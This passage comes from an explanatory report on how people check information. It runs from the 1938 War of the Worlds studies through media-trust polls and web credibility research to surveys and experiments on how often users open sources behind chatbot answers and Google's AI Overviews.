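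Listeners in the third group had the means and time to check, but they chose tests that the claim would pass whatever the result. Others asked a source that knew no more than they did. According to Time's *Radio*, a review of Cantril's book, police in Maplewood, New Jersey, told callers, "We know as much as you do," and advised them to keep listening to the radio.

The idea of studying how people checked apparently came from the researcher Herta Herzog, who interviewed frightened listeners in the weeks after the broadcast. Pooley and Socolow (2013), in *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars*, found the idea in her early memo and argue that the published book barely acknowledged her work.

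Cantril linked successful checking to what he called "critical ability", which he had no direct measure of, so he used education instead. In the CBS survey, 28% of listeners who had been to college took the play for news, compared with 36% of those with a high school education and 46% of those who had left after grammar school. The college group contained only 69 people. More educated people also tend to have higher incomes, and so are more likely to have a telephone, a newspaper subscription or other things that make checking easier.

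### How far the panic was real

Cantril's best-known figure, 1.2 million frightened listeners, comes from multiplying three estimates:

6 million listeners × 28% who took it for news × 70% of those who were frightened or disturbed ≈ 1.2 million

The first number, the size of the audience, is the least certain. Gallup's poll implied an adult audience of 9 million and a commercial ratings firm put the audience at about 4 million, so Cantril chose a figure in between. With 4 million listeners, the same calculation gives fewer than 800,000. The Library of Congress (2016) cites a telephone survey of 5,000 households that evening, in which only about 2% were listening to the play.

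In *The Hyped Panic Over 'War of the Worlds'*, Socolow objects that Gallup conducted its interviews six weeks after the broadcast, following heavy publicity. By then, some people who had only read about the programme may have claimed to have heard it. Lowery and De Fleur defend the poll, arguing that it reached small towns and homes without telephones, which the ratings firms tended to miss. Both points may be right, in which case the true audience lies between the two estimates.

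The word "frightened" is also imprecise. Campbell (2010) notes that Cantril's total combined people who were "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited", all ordinary reactions to a horror film. Cantril did not estimate how many people acted on their fear.

The 135 interviews are good evidence that people checked in these different ways, but not of how many people checked in each way. The researchers chose 107 of these people because the broadcast had badly frightened them, and found them largely through the interviewers' own inquiries. All lived in the New Jersey area, where the play was set.

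Newspapers may have had a motive to exaggerate the panic over the *War of the Worlds* broadcast. Pooley and Socolow argue that publishers wanted to discredit radio, which was competing with them for advertising (their article is summarised in the University of Maine's *'War of the Worlds' anniversary a timeless reminder of fact vs. fiction*). The press also treated some attempts to check the story as signs of panic. The headlines on The New York Times' *Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact* (1938) mentioned the calls that had swamped the police, but a person who phones the police to ask whether a report is true is trying to verify it.

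Some of the critics' evidence is also flawed. Poynter (2013) quotes Stanton's later recollection that listeners took the broadcast as a prank. Yet in his own survey's published table, 175 of 460 listeners (38%) said they had thought it was news, and CBS had good reason to play the episode down. The critics argue persuasively that there was no nationwide panic, but their case is weaker against the finding that a large minority of the audience believed the play for a time, which both surveys support.

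### What polls on trust measured

After the war, pollsters regularly asked which medium people believed. From 1959, Elmo Roper's polling firm asked Americans which version of a news story they would be most inclined to believe if radio, television, magazines and newspapers gave conflicting reports. Broadcasting reported that 32% chose newspapers and 30% chose television in the first survey. Television took the lead in 1961 and, according to Jacobson (1969), kept it in the later surveys of that decade.

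The 1959 result was surprising because the public had just learned that producers had rigged television quiz shows. Roper suggested that readers had discounted the newspapers' coverage of the scandal because newspapers and television were competitors. If so, readers were treating the newspapers much as Hume recommended treating a witness with a stake in the matter. But Roper was guessing, since the survey had not asked for reasons.

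For *Newspapers or Television*, Carter and Greenberg (1965) interviewed about 520 adults by telephone in the San Jose, California, area. They put Roper's question directly to half of them, of whom 46% chose television and 29% newspapers. The other half first estimated how much of the news in each medium they believed, and then 53% chose television and 22% newspapers. Asking another question first moved both figures by 7 percentage points.

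People also tended to believe the medium they already used. Among those who got most of their news from television, 81% would believe television if reports conflicted, while 48% of those who relied mostly on newspapers would believe newspapers. People who favored television often said they could see events happen, while those who favored newspapers mentioned accuracy, completeness or habit. The reasons Carter and Greenberg list do not include having compared a report with another source and found it reliable.

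Gallup has asked Americans since the 1970s how much they trust the mass media to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. In 1976, 72% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust, and by 2025 that had fallen to 28%. Someone who stops trusting the news may start comparing sources, switch to a more agreeable one or stop following the news altogether, so the decline does not show that people now check claims more.

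Pollsters measured trust far more often than checking because they could measure trust with one question, whereas people may not remember or admit whether they checked a claim. Researchers could observe checking on a large scale only after reading moved to the web, where clicks were recorded.

### How few channels protected audiences and exposed them

For much of the twentieth century, most viewers had only a few television channels. Britain had only the BBC until 1955, and three networks dominated American television for decades. Because much of the country saw the same broadcasts, competitors, officials and experts saw the mistakes too. American broadcasters needed a government licence, and from 1949 to 1987 the Federal Communications Commission's fairness doctrine required them to cover controversial public issues and present contrasting views. A viewer who never checked anything could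 therefore expect to hear some disagreement. But the doctrine dealt with balance rather than accuracy, and its enforcement depended largely on complaints. Critics argued that it encouraged stations to avoid controversy.

The same concentration gave owners and governments influence over what people heard. American newspaper owners used theirs openly in the 1940 presidential election. Time's *The Press* reports a survey in which 66% of 1,030 daily papers backed Wendell Willkie and 20% backed Franklin Roosevelt, who won with about 55% of the vote. This suggests that readers could resist an endorsement, which they could recognise as the paper's opinion. It shows little about the effect of less visible choices, such as which stories an owner left out.

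Governments could also stop people from hearing a second version of events. During Britain's General Strike of 1926, when most newspapers had stopped normal printing, the BBC kept the Labour leader Ramsay MacDonald off the air after the government objected. Nazi Germany made it a crime to listen to foreign broadcasts at the start of the Second World War. That same week, a German submarine sank the British passenger ship *Athenia*, and the German press suggested that Britain had done it. Americans could hear both accounts. In a 1939 Gallup poll, 60% blamed Germany, 9% did not and 31% were unsure. Americans could not inspect the evidence themselves, and the truth came out only after the war, but access to competing reports at least gave them a reason to doubt the German one.

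Omissions were especially hard for an audience to detect. In 1955 WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, cut off a network programme featuring the civil rights lawyer Thurgood Marshall and blamed cable trouble in an on-screen sign. Viewers could not easily tell a technical fault from a decision by the station. In 1964 the United Church of Christ had volunteers monitor a week of WLBT's broadcasts, and it used their records to challenge the station's licence. The FCC renewed the licence, but a federal court overturned that decision in 1969.

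## What studies of web users found about checking before AI assistants

A web user who doubted a report could look for a second source in seconds, while a reader of the *New York Sun* would have waited months to hear from Herschel. The web also made publishing cheaper, so users came across more pages that no editor had checked. Because websites and browsers can record clicks, researchers could compare what people said about checking with what they did.

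### What people said about checking

Flanagin and Metzger (2000), in *Perceptions of Internet information credibility*, asked 1,041 people how credible they found online information and whether they verified it. On the whole, respondents said they rarely verified it. *College student web use, perceptions of information credibility* reports that students verified online information even less than a more general group of adults did, although the students relied heavily on the web and found the information more credible.

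Most people who looked up health information online did not consistently check its source and date, even though mistakes about health can be harmful. *Online Health Search 2006* (Fox, 2006) reported on a telephone survey of 2,928 American adults. Of those who looked up health information online, about 15% said they always checked its source and date, and another 10% said they did so most of the time. The other three-quarters checked sometimes, hardly ever or never. Even those who always checked may not have verified the information, since that requires a second source.

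A similar survey in 2001 found that about a quarter always checked. Pew Research Center, which published both surveys, attributed the decline partly to less educated people coming online. In 2006, 9% of health seekers with a high school diploma always checked, compared with 20% of those with a college degree. But even 20% is below the overall 2001 figure, so the change in who was online cannot explain the whole decline. A change in survey methods may explain some of it.

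Health sites did not make checking easy. In a government-commissioned review of 102 sites, only 4% of the frequently visited ones gave the source of their information. Users also saw little reason to worry, as only 3% knew of anyone, themselves included, who had been seriously harmed by following online health advice. But people who never check may not find out that the advice was wrong.

These surveys relied on people describing their own behaviour accurately. Flanagin and Metzger (2007), in *The Role of Site Features, User Attributes, and Information Verification Behaviors*, studied how 574 people judged four kinds of website. According to Estrada (2007), in *UCSB Communication Professors Study Credibility and Contemporary Media*, people generally said they verified what they read, but their observed online behaviour suggested that they did not. Those who reported more checking tended to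 do less. Participants seemed to judge a site more by its design, complexity and depth than by whether they knew the organisation behind it.

### What eye movements and clicks showed

Users can accept a search engine's judgment about which pages deserve attention without examining it. For *In Google we trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues gave college students ten search tasks and tracked their eyes. One group saw Google's results in the original order, another saw the first two swapped, and a third saw all ten in reverse. Students strongly favoured links near the top, even when their descriptions were less relevant. Those with worse rankings looked at the results more carefully but were still less successful. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, likewise found that people took longer and succeeded less often when the right result was low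 on the page.

Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment with 25 German students in 2016. Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks in its usual place, about 55% when moved to second place and about 50% when moved to the bottom. Students who saw the reversed list spent an average of 37.6 seconds on the results page, compared with 16.5 seconds for the normal list. This time relevance affected clicks more than position did. Most of the students were taking courses related to library and information science, so they may have been unusually good at searching.

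Following the ranking saves time if the best page usually comes first. But it gives the company that sets the order some control over what people read. Other researchers have tested whether reordering search results can change how people vote.

Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, logged clicks on references in the English Wikipedia for four weeks in 2019, leaving out editors and bots. Readers clicked a reference in 0.29% of page views (0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on mobile devices). The articles linked to 24 million different web addresses, and 93% of those addresses received no clicks that month. Desktop readers can also see a reference by holding the mouse over its footnote number, but they did so in only about 1.4% of views.

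Many of those clicks were probably not attempts to check a claim. Readers clicked references more than twice as often on short articles as on long ones, and when an article grew substantially, its click rate fell. Piccardi and colleagues concluded that people mostly follow references when Wikipedia lacks the information they want. But readers can also check a claim by searching elsewhere, and someone looking up the year of a film may have nothing worth checking. The 0.29% figure therefore shows how rarely readers used the links Wikipedia provides for verification, not what share of them verified what they read. Those links were rarely used well before AI summaries gave people another reason not to click.

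*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which most internet users said they check facts online at least once a day. Both this and the Wikipedia data could be accurate, because people can check facts in other ways. But Flanagin and Metzger's 2007 study compared reports with behaviour, and it suggests that people reported more checking than they actually did. Some may have given the answer they thought they should give, or counted a glance at a second page as a check. Surveys about AI answers may well overstate how often people check them for the same reasons. Yazan and colleagues considered self-reports too unreliable, so they recorded which pages chatbot users opened.

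### How professional fact-checkers judge a website

Even people who try to check a website may do it badly. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) observed ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford University as they evaluated live websites. Participants could go anywhere online and said aloud what they were thinking.

In one task they compared articles about bullying from two American medical organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians is a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. In another task, participants had to evaluate minimumwage.com, a site that argued against raising wages. It named the Employment Policies Institute as its sponsor,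 but did not mention that a public relations firm working for restaurants and hotels had created both. For a third task, they had to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine students who sued California over teachers' job protections. The average scores were:

| Task (maximum score) | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the College's site (2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
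| Assess the Academy's site (2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Identify who was behind minimumwage.com (4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Find and confirm who funded the lawsuit (4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

All the fact-checkers considered the Academy more reliable, half the historians could not choose, and 60% of the students preferred the College. The fact-checkers also assessed the Academy's site accurately, so they had not simply distrusted everything.

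The groups differed mainly in how soon they left the College's page. Fact-checkers left after 32 seconds on average. The historians who left took 88 seconds and the students who left took 100, while two historians and nine students never left. They stayed to examine the logo, the layout, the ".org" address and the article's scientific appearance. Seven historians commented on the article's references, and one said, "I can trust this site." The ten references included two Yahoo News blogs and an online dictionary.

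The fact-checkers used lateral reading. On minimumwage.com, one of them proceeded as follows:

1. She looked at the article for six seconds, then clicked "About" and learned that the Employment Policies Institute ran the site.
2. She opened the institute's own site in a new tab and glanced at its description of itself, which she called "profoundly not helpful".
3. She searched for the institute's name in another tab to see what others said about it.
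4. She read the short descriptions in the search results before choosing one. She skipped the first four and opened an entry on SourceWatch, a site about lobbying and public relations, which called the institute one of several front groups.
5. She followed SourceWatch's citation to a radio story and searched the text for the institute's name. There she confirmed that a *New York Times* reporter had visited and seen no sign of a separate office.
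6. She returned to the article, now knowing whose interests it served.

She reached her conclusion about the institute in a little over two minutes, having read almost none of the original article. The fourth step, which Wineburg and McGrew call "click restraint", requires some knowledge of which sources are likely to be independent, as well as practice with search engines. One historian also tried to read laterally, but typed "minimum wage.com" with a space in it. Her results all came from the organisation she was investigating, so she gave up and went back to its site.

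Lateral reading was not always faster. In the lawsuit task, students took an average of 1 minute 42 seconds to find the name of the entrepreneur who had paid for it, while fact-checkers took 2 minutes 8 seconds. But some students used only a partisan site, whereas fact-checkers usually confirmed the name with a reputable news organisation.

The samples were small. Wineburg and McGrew also chose sites that concealed or played down who was behind them, so the gap may be narrower on ordinary websites. Participants knew they were being watched, so the experiment shows how well people check when given a reason to, not how often they check on their own.

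### Whether students can learn lateral reading

*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) tested six one-hour lessons that taught these methods to high school government classes in an American city. Over three months, the 271 students who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources than the 228 students in ordinary classes.

*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) evaluated a longer programme at a large public university that accepts all applicants. The same four instructors taught the new lessons to 136 students and the usual civics course to 94. The new lessons taught students to look for trusted coverage of a claim, find the original source, investigate who was behind it, and start again if they got stuck. Students practised on news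 stories, blog posts and images, and had three homework assignments.

Two weeks after the last lessons, these students were more likely than the others to read laterally and to judge correctly whether a source was trustworthy. Those who attempted more of the homework did better, though they may also have been more motivated. Neither how much students knew about the media beforehand nor how often they had said they read laterally made a clear difference.

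Both trials suggest that the skill needed to verify claims can be taught. They provide less evidence about whether students keep using it, because Brodsky and colleagues tested them soon after the course, with assignments that told them to assess a source. Outside class, students have to notice for themselves that a page needs checking.

### When searching makes a false story more believable

Media literacy campaigns often advise people to search online for anything suspicious. Aslett and colleagues tested this advice in five experiments with popular news articles. In the first, 3,006 Americans judged articles published in the previous 48 hours, and the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online first. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. Searching raised the share of people who called a false or misleading article true from roughly 30% to 36%.

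The later experiments used different designs, but the result was similar. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often people rated an article as true after Aslett and colleagues asked them to search:

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1* |
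| 3. As in 2, but months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As in 2, but articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0* |
| 5. Separate groups, with searches on Google recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly judged an article false changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false.

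One explanation is a data void, a subject or phrase on which a search engine finds little reliable information. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded people's queries and the first ten results. When the query was the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of that gap arose because such searches often returned the article itself. With the original article excluded, the figures were 57% and 18%.

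For example, among searches about a story that warned of an "engineered famine" in the United States, 63% of those that included both words returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" in front of it. Reputable news organisations were unlikely to use the phrase, so people who copied it mostly found sites that shared the story's point of view. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to copy a headline or web address.

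Only about 9% of queries were copied, so they accounted for about a quarter of the searches that returned an unreliable site. Most of the other searches that did so came from people who had chosen their own words.

Belief in false articles rose mainly among people whose search results included unreliable sites. Those who saw only very reliable sites believed the articles about as often as people who had not searched. Aslett and colleagues did not control which results people saw, so those who got poor results may have differed in other ways.

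Searching also increased belief in true articles, so the experiments do not show that it always makes judgment worse. With the effects found in the third experiment, someone who searched for information about 100 articles, 90 of them true, would accept about 4.2 more true articles and 0.7 more false ones than without searching. If only half were true, they would accept about 2.4 more true articles and 3.3 more false ones. People who search only when a story seems suspicious are probably closer to the second case.

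Other studies found that searching can correct a false belief. In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021) asked Japanese adults to look up a claim that Koreans with residency in Japan made up more than 20% of welfare recipients (the true figure was about 1.7%). After searching, 25.6% believed the claim, compared with 37.9% of a control group that looked up something else. The effect was largest among people who disliked South Korea, whom the researchers had expected to become more convinced. About half the original participants dropped out, although the two groups remained similar. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people also rated misleading videos as less credible after searching the web.

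The welfare claim that Kobayashi and colleagues tested was well known, and official statistics contradicted it. They also required people to search for at least five minutes. Many of the stories that Aslett and colleagues used were new or obscure, so there may have been no direct rebuttal to find. Waiting for rebuttals to appear does not seem to be enough, since searching still increased belief in false articles when people searched months after publication.

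These findings don't count against lateral reading, which involves choosing sources as well as searching for them. The instructions in Aslett and colleagues' experiments were much closer to simply telling people to search online, which is probably what most people do when they decide to check something.

### Whether search engines weaken memory

People can doubt a claim because of what they already know, so they may have fewer reasons to doubt claims if search engines make them remember less. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner's *Google Effects on Memory* (2011) is the best-known evidence that search engines do this. In one of its four experiments, people typed trivia into a computer. Those who thought the computer would erase the facts later remembered more of them than those who thought it would save them. In another, people remembered which folder held a fact better than they remembered the fact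 itself.

A third experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. After trying to answer difficult trivia questions, participants took longer to name the colour of computer-related words such as "Google", which suggested that the words were already on their minds. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated this experiment as part of a project to replicate experiments from 21 social science papers published in *Nature* and *Science*, and did not find the effect. Guido Hesselmann's replication in 2020 found no conclusive evidence for it either.

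Those failures concern the colour-naming test and do not settle whether people remember less when they expect a computer to save information. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remembered saved information less well, but only when they had reason to trust the computer to save it. This looks more like a sensible use of effort than damage to memory. People who rely on the computer this way may still remember fewer facts that could help them spot a wrong answer, but none of these experiments tested whether people became worse at noticing errors.

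## What people say they do and what browsing records show

Surveys may overstate how often people check AI answers, as they did with web pages. They are still the main evidence of how many people ask assistants for facts and how much they trust the answers, but browsing records are better evidence of what people do after getting an answer. Pollsters usually ask about "chatbots" (standalone assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini) separately from AI summaries in search results, and the figures for the two differ widely.

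### How many people get news from chatbots

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Oxford institute's annual Digital News Report, found that 10% of respondents across its markets used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. In the youngest age group 17% used chatbots for news, compared with 5% in the oldest. Among people who get news just once a day the figure was 7%, compared with 18% among the most intensive news consumers. Many of these users probably see the same stories elsewhere, so they could notice a mistake without setting out to check.

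In the United States, Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026. A year earlier the figure was 9%, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. The full answers were:

| How often US adults get news from chatbots | August 2025 | August 2026 |
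|---|---|---|
| Often | 2% | 3% |
| Sometimes | 7% | 12% |
| Rarely | 16% | 20% |
| Never | 75% | 65% |

These figures depend heavily on how the pollster asks. In August 2025 a quarter of adults said they got news from chatbots at least rarely. Six months later, when Pew asked what people ever used chatbots for, only 13% said news. Chatbot use was growing over that period, so the change in question almost certainly explains the drop. Someone who once asked ChatGPT about a storm may answer "rarely" when asked how often they get news from chatbots, but not think of news when asked what they use chatbots for.

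Few people say they use chatbots for breaking news or election information. In a Pew poll described in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 1% said they would go to a chatbot first for breaking news. Pew also surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026, about three weeks before the midterm elections, and 8% said they were using chatbots for information about those elections, mostly to learn about candidates and issues or to check facts (Van Green 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). But 8% of American adults is around 20 million people, and far fewer votes can decide a close election.

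### How many people ask assistants for other facts

Far more people use chatbots to search for information than to get news. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults that February, found that 49% used chatbots and 24% did so every day. Of all adults surveyed, 42% used them to search for information, 20% had used them for medical advice, and 13% used them for news. Among chatbot users, that is about 86% who search for information and about 27% who get news. A survey limited to news therefore misses most of the people who rely on a chatbot for facts.

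Records of conversations show a similar pattern. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, analysed about a million conversations from consumer accounts, using software to sort the messages by topic so that nobody had to read them. Requests for information rose from 14% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, and the researchers considered this use a close substitute for web search. Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, made up about another 29%, and answers of this kind also contain many factual claims. OpenAI staff took part in the research, and outsiders cannot inspect the conversations. The logs also don't record what users do outside the chat, such as checking an answer about a drug's side effects on a hospital's website.

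AI summaries in search results reach even more people, because nobody has to choose to use them. In the February survey, 60% of adults said they read these summaries. The share was 72% among adults under 30 (Pew Research Center, *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*, 2026). By August 2026, 77% said they saw the summaries at least sometimes, and another 9% were not sure how often they saw one. The share who saw them often or extremely often was 59%, up from 45% a year before. The increase could mean that search engines show more summaries, that people notice them more, or both (Eddy, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, 2026).

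Someone who has never opened a chatbot may still read answers from a language model every day. That person has not decided to trust an AI system and may not realise they had a choice.

### Who trusts the answers

In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of people who use chatbots for news said they trusted the news they got there, compared with 17% of people who did not. The average for everyone was 20%, which is close to the non-users' figure because non-users make up about 90% of the sample:

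0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17% ≈ 20%

A headline that only a fifth of people trust news from chatbots therefore mostly reflects the views of people who have not tried it. But even among people who had used chatbots for news, more than half did not say they trusted it.

The gap between users and non-users could have several causes. People who already trust AI may be more willing to try it, and regular use may persuade people that it works well. People who catch a chatbot in a bad mistake may also stop using it, so the remaining users would be the more trusting ones. The Reuters Institute found that trust and use are much more closely linked for chatbots than for social media, across both countries and individuals. It suggests that people seek out chatbots for news but often come across news on social media by accident.

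Doubt seems to keep many people away from chatbots. According to Pew Research Center's *The Briefing*, about three-quarters of Americans who do not use chatbots gave a lack of trust in the accuracy of the information as a major (45%) or minor (30%) reason. These people avoid overreliance by not using chatbots rather than by checking the answers, so they may also miss answers that are right.

Trust in search summaries is more lukewarm. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports that in August 2025, 53% of Americans who had seen the summaries had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trusted it a lot. About half (52%) called the summaries somewhat useful, and a fifth called them very or extremely useful. Republicans and Democrats gave almost identical answers. In a 2026 YouGov survey, only 28% of Americans trusted AI search,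 the lowest of 19 markets, according to Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search*. The two polls asked about different things, and "some trust" is an easy standard to meet. Neither result shows what a person does with a particular answer. Someone with only some trust in summaries in general may still accept a particular one because it concerns a simple fact or because they are in a hurry.

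### Whether users think they can spot errors

In its 2025 survey, Pew came closer to asking about discernment. Among Americans who got news from chatbots, 33% said they generally found it difficult to determine what was true, 24% found it easy and 42% were not sure. About half said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate. Haner reports that this share had risen to 57% by August 2026.

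These figures reflect the errors people think they have noticed, so they aren't error rates. If two people read the same 100 answers, ten of which are wrong, and one notices eight of the errors while the other notices none, the first will report more inaccuracy even though the second has accepted more false claims. People might also report a true claim as false because they dislike it. The rise from about half to 57% could therefore mean that chatbots made more mistakes, users got better at noticing them, or the people who started using chatbots for news that year were more suspicious than earlier users.

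The age differences are also hard to interpret. In 2025, 59% of users under 30 said they saw inaccurate news at least sometimes, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. Younger people use chatbots more, so they have more chances to encounter errors, and they may also be better at recognising them. If better recognition explains the gap, the older users who reported the fewest problems would be the most vulnerable to them.

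### How often users say they open a source

The Reuters Institute also asked how often people click through to the original news source. Across 27 markets, 4% said they always or often did so from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. It is easy to misread the 4% as a share of chatbot users, which would mean that 96% of them seldom open a source. In fact it is a share of all respondents, and only 9% of respondents in those markets used chatbots for news at all. Among users, the share is roughly

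4% ÷ 9% ≈ 44%

Both numbers are rounded, so the true figure could lie anywhere between about 37% and 53%. Nearly half of the people who get news from chatbots, then, say they regularly click through to the source. The comparison with search and social media fails because far more people use those for news, so a larger share of all respondents would click through from them even if each user clicked no more often. The low national figures have a similar explanation. Only 1% of British respondents said they often clicked through from chatbots, but few Britons get news from chatbots.

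People who clicked also gave their reasons. The most common reason in all three groups was to get more detail, but chatbot users gave it less often (51%) than search users (59%) or social media users (60%). Chatbot users were more likely than the others to say they wanted to verify the news or find out more about the source. This suggests that some chatbot users click because, unlike Ana in the passport example, they have a reason to doubt what they read.

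A third of users (33%) also said they had chatbots assess how reliable a news source was. This use ranked highly in places with little press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey, and in countries where few people trust the news, such as Hungary and Romania. It resembles lateral reading, except that the user gets one verdict instead of choosing among several sources. If the chatbot is wrong about the outlet, or its operator is biased against it, a reader who was trying to be careful ends up misled.

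The Reuters Institute warns that these self-reports may be inaccurate, a problem that browsing records avoid.

### What Google users clicked in March 2025

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. The procedure had three steps:

1. Pew collected every web address the participants visited in March 2025, which included 68,879 different Google searches.
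2. Between 7 and 17 April it ran the same searches again through an outside service and saved the first page of results, including any AI summary and up to three of the links it cited.
3. It compared the saved links with the address each participant had visited next. If they matched, Pew counted a click.

About 18% of the searches (12,593) produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% on pages without one. They clicked a source cited inside the summary in 1% of visits. They also ended their browsing session more often after pages with a summary (26%) than after pages without one (16%).

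Sources were nearly always available, since 88% of the summaries cited three or more, but people seldom opened them. The same was true of Wikipedia's readers and its references. *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*, from the technology blog Pixel Envy, likens the links to a book's endnotes because they show that a reference exists, but nobody expects readers to follow it.

In a statement printed in PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, Google said Pew's study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset that is not representative of Search traffic". The company added that it had not seen significant drops in total traffic to websites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged*, Google's summaries change from month to month and even between browsers, so the April results may differ from what participants saw in March. The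 article also quotes Duane Forrester, formerly of Microsoft's search engine Bing, who objected that Pew's sample was a tiny fraction of the nearly 500 billion searches Google handles each month.

Forrester's point about the fraction is weak. A sample's precision depends on its size and variety, and hardly at all on its share of the total, which is why a poll of a few thousand people can describe a country of 300 million. It does matter that the searches came from only 900 people, because one person's searches tend to resemble each other.

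The delay is a more serious problem, but it probably did not create the gap between 8% and 15%. If Pew sorted some searches into the wrong group more or less at random, the two groups would look more alike than they really were. But the delay could well have affected the measured click rates. If a participant clicked a link that had disappeared from the results by April, Pew would have recorded them as leaving Google for another site. It would have done the same if they clicked the fourth link in a summary, unless that link also appeared among the ordinary results. The 1% may therefore be somewhat too low.

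The best objection is that Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of searches than for others. Only 8% of searches of one or two words produced one, compared with 53% of searches of ten words or more and 60% of searches that began with a question word. Someone who types "facebook" wants to reach a website and has to click, while someone who types "how many ounces are in a pound" wants a number and might not have clicked on anything even if Google had shown only links. At least part of the gap in clicks that Pew found could therefore come from differences between the searches rather than from the summaries.

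In a later blog post, Google said that total clicks to websites had remained steady from one year to the next, according to eMarketer's *Google denies that AI Overviews harm referral traffic, but data says otherwise*. That could be true even if AI summaries reduce clicks per search, provided that people search more. Measuring the summaries' effect required removing them for some people and leaving everything else the same.

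### An experiment that hid the summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a Chrome extension to record people's searches and clicks. In January 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and the extension checked that they had been active online in the previous 20 days. The 1,065 people who qualified kept the extension installed for up to two weeks.

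The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. For 396 people it changed nothing. For 374 it deleted every AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. It redirected the remaining 295 people's searches to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Over 95% of people in each of the first two groups later said they had noticed no change to Google or were not sure whether they had.

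Agarwal and Sen released a draft in April and revised it in June, with nearly the same results. Google produced an Overview for about 41% of searches. The table gives the June figures for those searches, as reported by PPC Land, and two rows that follow from them:

| Searches for which Google produced an Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Average clicks on unpaid links to other websites | 0.37 | 0.62 |
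| Searches with no such click | 73% | 54% |
| Searches with at least one | 27% | 46% |
| Average clicks in searches that had any | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The Overviews cut clicks by 39.8% and increased the number of searches without a click by 34.5%. People who clicked at all opened about as many pages with or without them (last row), so the Overviews mainly affected whether people left Google.

On searches that produced no Overview, the extension had nothing to hide. If the two groups had differed in some other way, they would probably have clicked at different rates on these searches too. In the April draft, the averages were 0.63 and 0.66, a difference small enough to be chance. The two groups also made about the same number of searches, so Overviews did not offset the lost clicks by leading people to search more, at least within two weeks.

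The effect on one person is modest. In the April draft, a typical participant who saw Overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks and clicked 16 times on results pages that had an Overview. Hiding the Overviews added between seven and eight clicks, or roughly one every two days. Across everyone who uses Google, that adds up to a great many lost visits to websites.

Almost all the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 87% of them. When an Overview appeared lower down, hiding it made no difference. However, Google chose the positions, so searches with an Overview lower down may have been of a different kind. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks. Google's users have long favoured whatever comes first, and that is now often an Overview. The effect was clear in searches for information, which made up 71% of the total, but not in searches made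 to reach a particular site or buy something.

Links inside the Overviews did little to replace the lost visits. They received about 8% of all clicks, according to an article by Agarwal and Sen in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. The revised paper reports no meaningful difference between the groups in how long people stayed on a page, how often they pressed the back button, or how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything on the page. These measures were used to test Google's argument that people who click after reading an Overview are more interested in the page they open.

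At the end of the trial, people with and without AI Overviews both rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* that Overviews took visitors from websites without making search better. That is a fair reading of the ratings, but people can be satisfied with a wrong answer. The experiment did not test whether either group ended up knowing more or believing fewer false things, which is what matters for reliance.

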